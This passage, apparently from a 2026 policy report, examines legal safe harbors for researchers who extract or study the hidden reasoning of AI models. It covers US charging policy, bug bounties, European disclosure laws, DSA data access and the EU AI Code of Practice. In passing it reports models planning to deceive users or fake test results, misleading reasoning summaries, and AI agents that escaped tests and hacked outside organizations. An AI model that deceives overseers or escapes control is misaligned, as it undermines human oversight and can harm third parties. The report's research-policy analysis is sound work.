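| Named abuses | Using or keeping the information in a way that helps people infringe copyright | Extorting the owner |

The department had to leave out the condition about authorization, because the policy covers people who access computers without authorization and the condition would have excluded all of them. It also added online services, which is important for AI because people reach closed models through them.

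"Solely" is the strictest word in the definition, because few researchers have only one purpose. Green was curious and had a blog to write. Xint earned $6,000 and some publicity. In the 2018 exemption round, Felten and Halderman, both computer scientists, asked the Copyright Office to delete the word and the condition on how researchers use their results, but the definition still contains both. A sensible prosecutor would overlook the hope of a bounty or a publication, because researchers earn those by finding the flaw. But someone who also wants the recovered text to train a model has a separate purpose.

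The condition about harm depends on how the research was planned, so a researcher who used their own accounts and sent few requests could meet it even if something went wrong on the provider's server. Care also applies to publication. In the AI studies that the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed in 2024, researchers withheld harmful outputs, shortened them or printed only a few examples.

Neither version requires researchers to tell the company what they found, although a prompt report is probably the best evidence that they meant to improve security. The Department of Justice warned when it announced the policy that calling something security research is "not a free pass", and its example of bad faith is extortion. Threatening to release recovered reasoning unless the company pays would be extortion, but claiming a bounty under the company's published program is not.

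### What the charging policy does

Federal prosecutors should decline a case under the CFAA if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. They must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the statute. If they want to go ahead against its advice, they must inform the deputy attorney general and sometimes get that official's approval.

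Under the policy, the department also will not charge someone, whether or not they are a researcher, merely for breaking the terms of a web service that anyone can join. It will charge a user with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration closes off part of the computer. But the barrier does not have to be effective, so a prosecutor could still count a provider's encryption as a barrier after researchers have bypassed it.

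The department considers people unauthorized once they have received and understood a clear written demand to stop. A banned researcher who opens a new account after such a demand could therefore be committing a crime, but prosecutors should still decline the case if the research was in good faith. The company could sue anyway, as Facebook sued Power Ventures.

Legal experts told researchers to remain cautious for this reason. Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, reported that researchers cannot use the policy as a defense in court and that it does not protect them from civil suits. A legal commentary on Mondaq also doubted that the policy would much change how the department handles cases. The department expressly says the policy creates no right a defendant could enforce. State prosecutors do not have to follow it, and it does not cover other federal charges, such as theft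 of trade secrets. The department could also withdraw it without asking Congress. EFF called the policy an important step forward but still wanted major reform of the CFAA.

### Security flaws and safety flaws

Neither version of the definition specifies what a security flaw is. In ordinary use, it is a weakness that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another person's data. Passwords leaking through encrypted reasoning blocks clearly qualify. A summary that makes a remembered answer look like a calculation does not, because nobody gains access to anything. Whether a model's plan to deceive its user qualifies depends on the plan. A plan to send the user's files to a stranger is a security problem, but a plan to fake the model's test results probably is not.

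Both versions use the word "safety" only in the condition on how researchers use their results. They cover testing a security flaw to make people safer, but may not cover testing whether a model deceives people, however careful the researcher is.

This gives safety researchers a reason to disguise their work. A cautious lawyer would advise them to describe the project as a test of the encryption and to treat the model's reasoning as a by-product. The August paper roughly fits that description, since the team noticed the misleading summaries while doing security research. Nothing suggests that the team structured the work this way for legal cover, but under a good definition, no one would gain from doing so.

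AI researchers have asked to be treated the same as security researchers. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) pointed the Copyright Office to an open letter, signed by more than 350 people, complaining that AI researchers have weaker legal protection. In April 2024, HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the Justice Department to explore a policy for good-faith testing of AI trustworthiness.

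Justice officials were sympathetic, and the computer crime section wrote that research into bias and other potentially harmful outputs could be as critical as computer security research, according to NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). Nicole Argentieri, then a senior official in the criminal division, announced that the division would update its vulnerability disclosure framework to account for good-faith research into AI systems, according to the Department of Justice. That framework advises organizations on how to receive reports of flaws, so updating it would not change whom prosecutors charge. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* adds that Argentieri wanted the Copyright Office to clarify that its exemption covers research into bias and "other harmful and unlawful outputs".

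NTIA argued that the Office could do that without a new exemption because a biased or discriminatory output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Register declined to adopt this reading because nobody had requested it through the proper process, the evidence might not have supported it, and most of the researchers lacked the authorization that the exemption requires. She did not say that NTIA had misread the phrase, and her point about authorization does not apply to the charging policy, so the Justice Department could still adopt NTIA's reading for its own prosecutors.

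NTIA also drafted a definition of "good-faith AI trustworthiness research". It keeps the conditions on care and use, but covers testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs" and drops the need for authorization. This is much closer to what safety researchers do, but it fits hidden reasoning poorly because it mostly covers outputs. A misleading summary of a model's reasoning is an output, but not an obviously harmful one, and a deceptive plan may never reach the user. To cover hidden reasoning, the definition would have to include research into how a model arrives at its answers and whether the provider describes that process accurately.

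The gap in protection was still there this year. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne was building a voluntary framework for companies to protect people who study AI safety and "unexpected" behaviors.

### Good faith in the four cases

A subscriber who asks a model for its reasoning out of curiosity is not testing for a flaw, so the definition does not cover them. They do not need the definition to protect them from prosecution, because the department does not charge people merely for breaking a website's terms. But a provider that was lenient only with researchers could still suspend them for asking one question.

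In the own-block case, Green meets every part of the definition fairly easily, since he tested for a flaw using secrets he had planted and then reported the results. On a strict reading, another researcher who extracted reasoning from their own sessions with the same care, but did so to learn whether the model discloses using a hint, would have the wrong purpose. Protecting only one of these projects makes little sense, because both expose the provider to similar risks.

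Section 1201's own exception for authorized security testing would help neither of them. A congressional report on the law, quoted by Digital Law Online, compares unauthorized testing to trying the lock on someone else's door. That comparison fits an encrypted block poorly, because the customer has the block and only the provider has the key.

The public-log team meets the conditions on purpose and use, since it investigated a leak and warned companies that could stop it. It does less well on care, because it may have opened more logs than it needed and it printed parts of users' keys. A prosecutor would probably still decline the case, but more care would have made that decision easier.

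A competitor that collects hidden reasoning to train a rival model does not meet the purpose or use requirements for good-faith research. Reporting the flaw afterwards would not change that, because the competitor did not extract the text solely to investigate the flaw.

### Harder variants

Neither version of the definition forbids a researcher from publishing the full method for extracting hidden reasoning, and other researchers need the details to check the work. Digital Law Online is stricter about the statute's security testing exception, which it says does not excuse publishing the techniques used to crack a system. The timing of publication seems a better test than how much of the method is published. After a fix, people can mostly use the method to learn how to avoid the same mistake. Before a fix, it also helps distillers, so the researcher should at least have given the provider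 a fair chance to respond. Anthropic had that chance with Green's report and dismissed it.

A researcher may also have a good reason to keep the recovered text as a dataset, because nobody could check the findings if it were deleted. But a large enough dataset is also useful for distillation, and thieves can copy it even if the researcher never meant to share it. The copyright exemption has a condition on how researchers keep information, but that condition concerns only copyright infringement, and the charging policy has no equivalent. A new definition could let researchers keep a limited amount of text from their own sessions, under restricted access, for as long as others need it to verify the results. It should be much stricter about text from strangers' sessions.

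An employee of a rival lab could be as sincere as an academic, and excluding all such employees would lose some of the best-qualified researchers. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, for example. But a rival lab benefits from a competitor's embarrassment and from seeing its model's reasoning, so the employee would struggle to meet the "solely" requirement. A promise not to train on the text is not enough, because outsiders cannot check whether the lab keeps it. The employee's claim of good faith would be more convincing if a university held the text and the lab received only the findings.

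The hardest case is a team that decodes strangers' secrets in order to warn them. Its motive is good, but it would be reading people's private information without their consent. Decoding may also be unnecessary, since the team could send the August team's general warning to everyone who had posted a log with its reasoning blocks intact. The argument for decoding is that people ignore general warnings and would act faster if told which password had leaked. That might justify an automated search for passwords and keys, provided that no person reads the rest and the team contacts the people affected.

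### Tests of motive and tests of conduct

The charging policy tests both motive and conduct, since the defendant must have intended to do good-faith research and actually done it. Motive has to matter, because a researcher and a distiller can send the same requests. But motive is hard to prove and easy to fake, and distillers have already posed as researchers to get accounts. A strict test of motive also punishes honest people with mixed reasons for their work.

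Conduct is easier to check than motive. A safe harbor could depend on how many blocks researchers decoded, whose they were, what they kept and when they reported the flaw. Researchers can also tell before they start whether their conduct will qualify, but they can only guess how a stranger will see their motives. However, a competitor could keep to the limits on each of many accounts and train on the combined text. Protection should probably depend on conduct, with motive used only to disqualify people, for instance when there is evidence of extortion or of training a rival model.

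Even security researchers do not know how these tests will be applied. Synack's *How far can ‘good-faith’ hacking go?* reported that experts had questions about the limits of the 2022 definition within about a week of its release. SC Magazine's *The (still) unanswered questions around the CFAA and ‘good faith’ security research* later reported that the government had more work to do on defining good faith, and that a Justice official urged researchers to "take the W" (accept the win) in the meantime.

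Who applies the definition depends on the dispute. A court decides whether someone qualifies for the copyright exemption, a prosecutor decides whether the charging policy applies, and a provider decides whether to close the account. They could reach different conclusions about the same experiment.

The provider can decide fastest whether research was done in good faith, and it has the best records. But it is also the least impartial judge of a researcher who has just shown that its summaries mislead people. A court is independent, but by the time it rules, the researcher may have lost their account and months of work. A university ethics board can review a plan before the work begins, but it cannot see the provider's records, and independent researchers may not have a board to ask.

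An outside panel could do better if it could see both the researcher's data and the provider's records. It would be most useful in disputes like the public-log case, where someone has to weigh the team's warning against the privacy of the people whose logs the team opened. But the panel could protect a researcher's account only if the provider had agreed beforehand to accept its decisions.

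## Safe harbors for security and platform researchers

If AI providers promised in advance not to act against good-faith researchers, they would be following an established practice. Many companies already tell outsiders how they may attack the company's systems and promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. The US government has ordered its civilian agencies to do the same. Belgium and Portugal protect security researchers by law, and the EU has given researchers a right to some of the data that large online platforms hold.

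The easiest way to judge such schemes is to count the flaws that researchers report and the flaws that owners fix. It would also help to know how many researchers the rules have saved from prosecution and how many criminals have misused them to avoid punishment, but those numbers are much harder to get. Prosecutors seldom announce the cases they decide not to bring, and criminals who aren't caught don't need to invoke the rules in their defense.

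### What a promise not to sue covers

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out which systems outsiders may test, which methods they may use and where to send a report. A bug bounty program adds payment. Both often come with a promise, described in *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025), that the company will not take legal action against researchers who follow its rules and act in good faith.

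Woolslayer is a lawyer at HackerOne, which offers its customers a standard version of the promise. A company that adopts it authorizes good-faith research, even when the research bypasses technical protections, and waives any terms of service that conflict with that research. This addresses most of the American law that worries people who probe hidden reasoning. Access that the owner has authorized does not violate the CFAA, bypassing a technical protection with the copyright owner's authority is not circumvention, and a researcher cannot breach a term that the company has waived.

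A safe-harbor promise binds only the company that makes it. If OpenAI adopted HackerOne's text, someone whose passport number turned up in a public log could still sue the team that decoded it. The company also decides what its policy covers, and in 2024 several AI companies' policies did not cover jailbreaks. Woolslayer concedes that company promises "can only go so far on their own" and wants governments to back them with legislation.

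### The US government's programs

The US government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran from April 18 to May 12, 2016. The Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016) explains that hackers received legal consent to use specific techniques against the department's websites. The department invited more than 1,400 people, and over 250 of them reported at least one flaw, according to the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's first bug bounty exceeded all expectations*. The department accepted 138 flaws as genuine and new, and fixed them all within little more than a month of the program's end. The pilot cost $150,000, or about $1,100 per flaw.

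The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* notes that the department had a team standing by to fix flaws as they came in, which helps explain why the repairs were fast.

In November 2016 the department opened a permanent program that accepts reports from anyone but does not pay for them. The program had processed 50,000 reports by March 2024, the DoD Cyber Crime Center announced. A large share of such reports are no use. At one point the department had judged 25,762 of them "actionable", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The proportion was similar in a week-long paid event in July 2022, which produced 349 actionable reports out of 648, according to The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities*. An AI provider that invited reports about hidden reasoning should expect to spend a good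 deal of staff time on the half that are not actionable.

People will evidently look for flaws without payment if the owner gives them permission, although some do it for the reputation. But the number of reports is a poor guide to how much the legal protection matters. The permanent program received about 300 reports a month before the pandemic and 2,000 a month in fiscal year 2021, and then the number fell back. The legal protection had not changed, but hackers stuck at home had more time to look for flaws.

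In September 2020 the federal government extended the idea to its civilian agencies when CISA (2020), its cybersecurity agency, ordered each of them to publish a disclosure policy for its internet-accessible systems. HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01* lists what a policy must contain, including the types of testing it allows and a commitment not to recommend or pursue legal action. Agencies may not limit testing to vetted people or American citizens. Researchers face no deadline for reporting, and an agency may ask them to delay publication only for a reasonable time.

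Agencies had until September 2022 to bring all their internet-accessible systems under their policies. FedScoop later reported that CISA was still working with a small number of agencies that had not fully complied, which is a respectable record for an order covering most of the federal government. But the owners of these systems had all agreed to the testing, or a superior had agreed for them, so a researcher testing a system whose owner objects needs a different kind of protection.

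### Rules that work without the owner's consent

Three European countries have rules that can protect a researcher who never asked the owner:

| | Is the owner's consent needed? | Deadline for reporting | Limits on publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands (guidelines, 2013) | No, though prosecutors consider whether the researcher followed the owner's policy | As soon as possible | Researcher and owner agree on a date, usually within 60 days for software |
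| Belgium (law, 2023, revised 2024) | No, except for the police, the military, the intelligence services and a few other bodies | A short notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 | Only with the national cybersecurity agency's agreement |
| Portugal (law, 2025) | No | Immediately | Findings stay confidential while the owner deals with them |

The Dutch approach relies on prosecutors' judgment. In January 2013 the country's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines on disclosing flaws. That March the public prosecution service told its staff how to treat hackers who said they were helping. Prosecutors ask whether the hacker served an important public interest, whether they did more than necessary, and whether they could have used a less intrusive method.

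Dutch courts have applied much the same test. In February 2013 a court fined Henk Krol, a politician, €750. Krol had opened medical records at a diagnostic center with a password that a patient had overheard, and had printed some of them. The court accepted that exposing the weak security was in the public interest, but found that he had gone further than he needed to. For similar reasons, a court in The Hague in 2014 convicted a man who had broken into a hospital's server. But in December 2020 Dutch prosecutors decided not to charge Victor Gevers, who said he had guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account that October, because he had met the conditions for responsible disclosure.

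Green would probably pass the Dutch test because he used secrets he had planted himself. The August team served a public interest at least as strong as Krol's, but a Dutch prosecutor might well ask why it had not stopped after a sample of the logs.

### Belgium and Portugal put it into law

Belgium's protection began in February 2023, and the country's cybersecurity agency called it Europe's first comprehensive national safe harbor, according to PortSwigger's *Belgium launches nationwide safe harbor for ethical hackers*. Under the current conditions, set out in the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB*, researchers may enter a computer without permission, copy data and possess hacking tools, but only as far as necessary to show that a flaw exists. They normally may not use malware, phishing or brute-force password guessing, or ask for money unless the owner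 agreed to a reward beforehand.

The agency expects researchers to log their actions so they can prove they reported on time. If they come across personal data, they become responsible for it under EU privacy law and must delete it once the procedure is over.

The protection covers only specific computer and secrecy offenses. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) notes that it does not cover breaking into a building. Soon after the law took effect, the law firm DLA Piper (2023) listed civil liability among the open questions. More importantly for AI, the law protects people only in Belgium, so a researcher in Brussels who probes a model on an American server could still face a claim in California.

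A 24-hour deadline suits the reporting of a leaked password but would make it hard to study a model's reasoning. Under Belgian rules, the August team would have had to send the providers full instructions within three days of discovering that it could recover reasoning. The providers might then have blocked the method before the team had compared any summaries with the original text. The Belgian rules also define a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so misleading summaries would not count as one.

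Portugal's law resembles Belgium's, but it took effect on April 3, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026), so there has been little time for results. Under the conditions listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*, researchers must not disrupt a service, copy data unnecessarily or use social engineering (tricking people into giving them access), and they must delete what they obtained within 10 days of the vulnerability being fixed.

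Two of the Portuguese conditions would cause trouble for people who probe hidden reasoning. Researchers may not violate data protection law, which would be a serious obstacle for the public-log team. They also may not act for economic advantage. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law* (2025) explains that ordinary professional pay is acceptable, but it is unclear whether a bounty like Xint's would be. Belgium's rule is clearer because it expressly allows rewards the owner agreed to in advance.

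Accounts of the duty to report differ. Woolslayer writes that researchers must tell the owner and the national cybersecurity authority, but Infosecurity Magazine names the data protection regulator. Researchers whose defense depends on telling the right office will want official guidance.

### Reform in Germany and the UK

Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 to amend section 202a, the offense in the Modern Solution case. Under the draft, access would not be unauthorized if the researcher meant to find a flaw and report it to someone who could fix it, and if the access was necessary for that purpose. The draft did not require the owner's consent or set a deadline in hours. The governing coalition collapsed the same month, and the draft had not become law by September 2025, when the Modern Solution case ended.

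The draft would have given the programmer in that case a much better defense because he had raised the problem with the company, but he would still have had to justify his screenshots.

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and has no defense for researchers. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised one in December 2025. In February the opposition proposed a clause in a bill that would have required the government to review the need for a defense within a year of the bill becoming law, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). In May the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, put reform of the Act into a National Security Bill, as Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported.

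The plan is much narrower than researchers had hoped. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* quotes unnamed people briefed on the plan, who say the defense would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, so they could not confirm it was real. They would have to do the work in person, which leaves it unclear whether work done by AI agents would be covered. They would also need to be British and hold a professional accreditation that only about 300 people have, roughly 0.4% of the workforce.

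These details come from critics of the plan, and the Home Office says it is still refining the proposal. If the details are accurate, the plan would help nobody in the four test cases. None of the four involves scanning, and Green and the August team could not have shown that hidden reasoning leaked if they had been required to stop at the first sign of it. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objects that a rule based on credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

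A British company that works with the police asked a senior officer about its legal position after entering a criminal's network. The officer told it not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers replied that nobody can run a business or buy insurance on that basis. The same objection applies to some extent to the Dutch guidelines, but those give prosecutors published questions to answer, and researchers can look up how the courts answered them.

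### A legal right to platform data

Social media researchers often need data that only the platform has, and immunity from lawsuits doesn't give them access to it. On paper, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The article provides two kinds of access. For data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts, researchers apply to the platform, which must grant access to those who meet the law's conditions. For internal data, a national regulator must first approve the researcher. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says the Irish regulator makes the final decision for all platforms established in Ireland, including most of the largest ones.

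Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections, and will use it only for that purpose, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Once the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform cannot simply refuse, which is a major advantage over access by permission, but it may ask for changes, for example because the data would expose trade secrets. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* adds that the platform can also go to mediation or challenge the request in the Irish courts.

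### The first applications

On the day the application portal opened in October 2025, Goanta and Iamnitchi and a colleague requested TikTok's data on paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election, as *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes. Some of the data was public content that TikTok's own research tool failed to deliver, and some was internal, such as guidelines for moderators. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria.

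The applicants all worked at Dutch universities, and two had taken part in a pilot for this procedure. They still failed to prove that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that made the decision. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and assumed that Dutch law would govern the process, but the regulator's assessment was only an opinion and the decision fell under Irish law.

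Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and still support the law. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal case that the whole university brings, with its lawyers and data protection staff involved from the start. They also doubt that scholars can always publish results from such sensitive data in the usual way, because nobody outside the team is allowed to see the data and check the work. Readers of METR's redacted reports face a similar problem.

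The European Commission counted 49 applications for data access by May 19 (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, though regulators were getting closer to granting it (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Seven months is early for a new procedure that runs through one small country's regulator, but it is longer than most AI models now stay at the front of the field. A researcher who waited that long to study a model's reasoning might receive data about an obsolete product.

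### Enforcement against X

The right to public data has had more effect, because the Commission has already enforced it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On and What to Expect* lists the failure to provide access to public data as one of three grounds. The Commission objected that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for instance by scraping. In the disputes over probing, no American court has penalized a company for using its terms to keep researchers out.

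In July the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations of the Digital Services Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). AliExpress, the shopping site, avoided a fine by making commitments that the Commission accepted. Researchers' access to usable data from either company is a better test of enforcement than the size of the fine.

The EU's Digital Services Act may soon affect research on hidden reasoning. According to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the social scientist Katrin Weller said in a September conference talk that the EU had newly designated ChatGPT under the Act. The EU classed it as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI systems. A vetted researcher could then request samples of ChatGPT's reasoning, perhaps to study how the model generates answers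 to voters' questions about candidates. OpenAI would presumably reply that the reasoning is a trade secret, and the regulator would have to decide whether a secure reading room or a smaller sample met that objection. A researcher studying whether models cheat at mathematics would have trouble tying a request to a systemic risk, as the Act requires.

### Access that companies took back

Before the EU law, researchers mostly relied on the access platforms chose to offer. Twitter, now X, gave academics free access to its API until 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) argues that researchers lost this access just as demand for independent evidence was growing, since governments now want to know whether new safety measures for teenagers work.

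*Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarizes a British taskforce report's finding that researchers still face significant barriers. They can still buy access from X, but Goanta and Iamnitchi describe the fees as high. The two companies that withdrew their tools broke no promise, because they had offered access as a favor. A study that needed several years of data ended when the companies withdrew access.

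The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had proposed an alternative in August 2018. It wrote to Facebook on behalf of journalists and researchers whose work the company's terms prohibited, to ask for a safe harbor in those terms. The safe harbor would have let people collect public information automatically and use temporary accounts for research if they aimed to inform the public about a matter of public concern, protected users' privacy, and did not sell what they collected or pass it to data brokers.

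Under this proposal, nobody needs advance approval, and journalists qualify as easily as professors, whereas the EU's vetted route excludes anyone not affiliated with a research organization. The drawback is that disputes about who qualifies arise only after the data has left the platform. Facebook had some reason to worry about that after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of tens of millions of its users through an academic's app. Facebook did not adopt the exception, and three years later it suspended the New York University researchers. The institute has since argued for putting the safe harbor into legislation, so that platforms could not refuse it. Nobody has tried it in practice, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

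### What the working programs have in common

The most productive programs let anyone take part without applying. The Pentagon's permanent program processed tens of thousands of reports, while the EU's vetted route attracted 49 applications in seven months. Vetting explains only part of the difference. An agency benefits from learning about a flaw it can fix, whereas a platform that hands over internal data mostly gets criticism in return. Research on hidden reasoning can help a provider fix flaws or expose it to criticism. A provider will usually welcome a report from someone like Xint, but it will be much less glad to hear that its summaries mislead customers. The success of bug bounties is therefore good evidence for protecting reports of leaks, but the record of platform research is a better guide to how companies will treat studies of their models' reasoning.

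Reports to the Pentagon were also useful because somebody was ready to act on them. OpenAI and Anthropic set Green's report aside, and a promise not to sue him would not have changed that.

Protections for researchers have lasted where the organizations being studied could not cancel them. CISA's order requires federal agencies to have a vulnerability disclosure policy, so an agency cannot drop its policy because a report embarrassed it. Twitter and Meta, by contrast, closed their research tools without needing anyone's consent.

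There is little evidence about whether such defenses are abused. British officials reportedly fear that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups campaigning for reform answer that Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported any difficulty in prosecuting cybercriminals, though Germany's place on that list is questionable given the Modern Solution case. Still, it is hard to see how a thief would use the Belgian defense, which requires them to report the break-in to the authorities within a day. This requirement would also deter a company that extracts reasoning to train a rival model, because reporting the flaw would end its access to the reasoning. It would not stop a company that collected everything it wanted in the first 24 hours, so Belgium's separate ban on profiting from a flaw is also needed.

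Evidence about prosecutions is nearly as scarce. Gevers is a clear example of someone who avoided prosecution because of published criteria, but Krol was convicted under the same kind of test. A few cases cannot establish how many researchers would have stayed silent without the rules, or how many stay silent despite them.

None of the European criminal laws would stop a provider from closing a researcher's account. Losing an account matters more to people who probe hidden reasoning, who usually need the provider's service for every experiment, than to someone testing a hospital's website from outside. HackerOne's standard promise comes closest to preventing this, since a company that has waived its terms can hardly cite them as grounds for a ban, but it does not oblige the company to keep anyone as a customer.

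## Forms of protection for AI research

HackerOne's standard promise to security researchers does not oblige a company to keep their accounts open. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 other researchers, proposes that AI companies make a second promise to keep those accounts open. Since then, HackerOne has written a safe harbor for AI research, and the EU has persuaded most large providers to promise not to retaliate against certain evaluators. All of these protections depend on the fourth premise of the argument for protection, that a rule can cover honest researchers without protecting people who copy or misuse what they find.

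### The legal and technical safe harbor

Longpre's group drafted wording for both promises. In the legal safe harbor, the company agrees to treat good-faith research as authorized under the CFAA, bring no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the work was done in good faith.

In the technical safe harbor, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, restores any it wrongly suspended, and offers a transparent appeal. It also agrees not to limit research on the grounds that the results may be against its interests. In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it,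 and delete their copies. The company cannot be the only judge of whether they acted in good faith.

The group offers two ways to tell researchers from abusers. Universities and nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through institutional API keys, and answer for any misuse. Or researchers could register their affiliations and goals before starting, and an independent reviewer could consult that record if the company suspends them. Registration suits research on hidden reasoning better, because a university that has to answer for misuse may not want to vouch for a project whose purpose is to get around a safeguard.

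The paper acknowledges several of the proposal's gaps. A company's promise not to sue does not stop prosecutors from bringing charges, and the proposal's wording assumes American law. The group also concedes that wider access conflicts with protecting a company's intellectual property, and that the risk of misuse needs more empirical study. For research on hidden reasoning, the conflict with intellectual property is the main difficulty.

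Companies have adopted parts of the safe harbor idea. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues report in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that OpenAI's safe harbor now also covers "model issues research". Anthropic started paying for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous subjects. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allows deliberate attacks on its models if people report the results, but it makes no explicit legal promise. None of these measures is aimed at hidden reasoning. Klyman and colleagues want governments to require safe harbors if companies do not adopt them voluntarily.

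### HackerOne's version

On January 20, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can add to their vulnerability programs. It covers probing a model's behavior, its unintended outputs and ways around its safety measures, so a researcher studying deception would not have to present the work as a test of encryption. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide lists the recommendations behind the statement, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on how outsiders should report flaws in AI.

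Two of HackerOne's principles would be valuable in any safe harbor. A company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively after a disagreement.

But adopting the statement does not change what a program covers, so a provider could display the badge and still exclude hidden reasoning. The statement also does not protect people from suspension, only from legal action. Every new HackerOne program gets the older security statement by default, but companies must opt in to the AI one. HackerOne names the UK Ministry of Defence and General Motors as organizations that offer a safe harbor but names no adopter of the AI version.

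### What the EU's Code promises evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce their models' risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter was written by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. It does not list Meta, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

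Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to the chains of thought of those models "if available". Hidden reasoning is better read as available, though a provider might argue otherwise, because the same part of the Code suggests that companies monitor "hidden chains-of-thought", and the reasoning is available to the company whose servers decrypt it. The commitment does not cover models that are no riskier than one the company has already assessed.

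The companies also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for what they publish. Suspending an account is surely technical retaliation, so on paper the Code provides both halves of what Longpre's group wanted. The evaluators have to meet five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the service.
- They do not deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully. If they come across any, they collect only what they need, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
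- They do not use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may not hold up publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

These conditions are sensible, and a safe harbor for everyone else could include most of them. But the protection covers only evaluators the companies choose, using criteria they must publish. The evaluators' work must also concern a "systemic risk", such as a model that helps make biological weapons or escapes human control. A study of whether models plan to deceive people would qualify, but a study of misleading summaries of mathematics probably would not. Green's weekend project would have had no protection.

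### Enforcement since August

The Commission could do little about a broken promise until August 2, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

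The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions because their agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes a Euronews report in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring", among other things. The Commission also wants to know about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Officials can hardly judge the companies' answers without evidence about the models' reasoning.

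Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, though the European Commission says it has only sent requests so far. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents during internal research.

None of this has tested the promise not to retaliate. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the AI Office accepts reports of suspected violations from anyone, so an evaluator who lost an account could complain. But the fines are for breaking the Act, and the Code is voluntary, so the evaluator would probably have to show that the suspension also left a serious risk unexamined. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and one researcher's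 account is unlikely to be a priority.

### American bills

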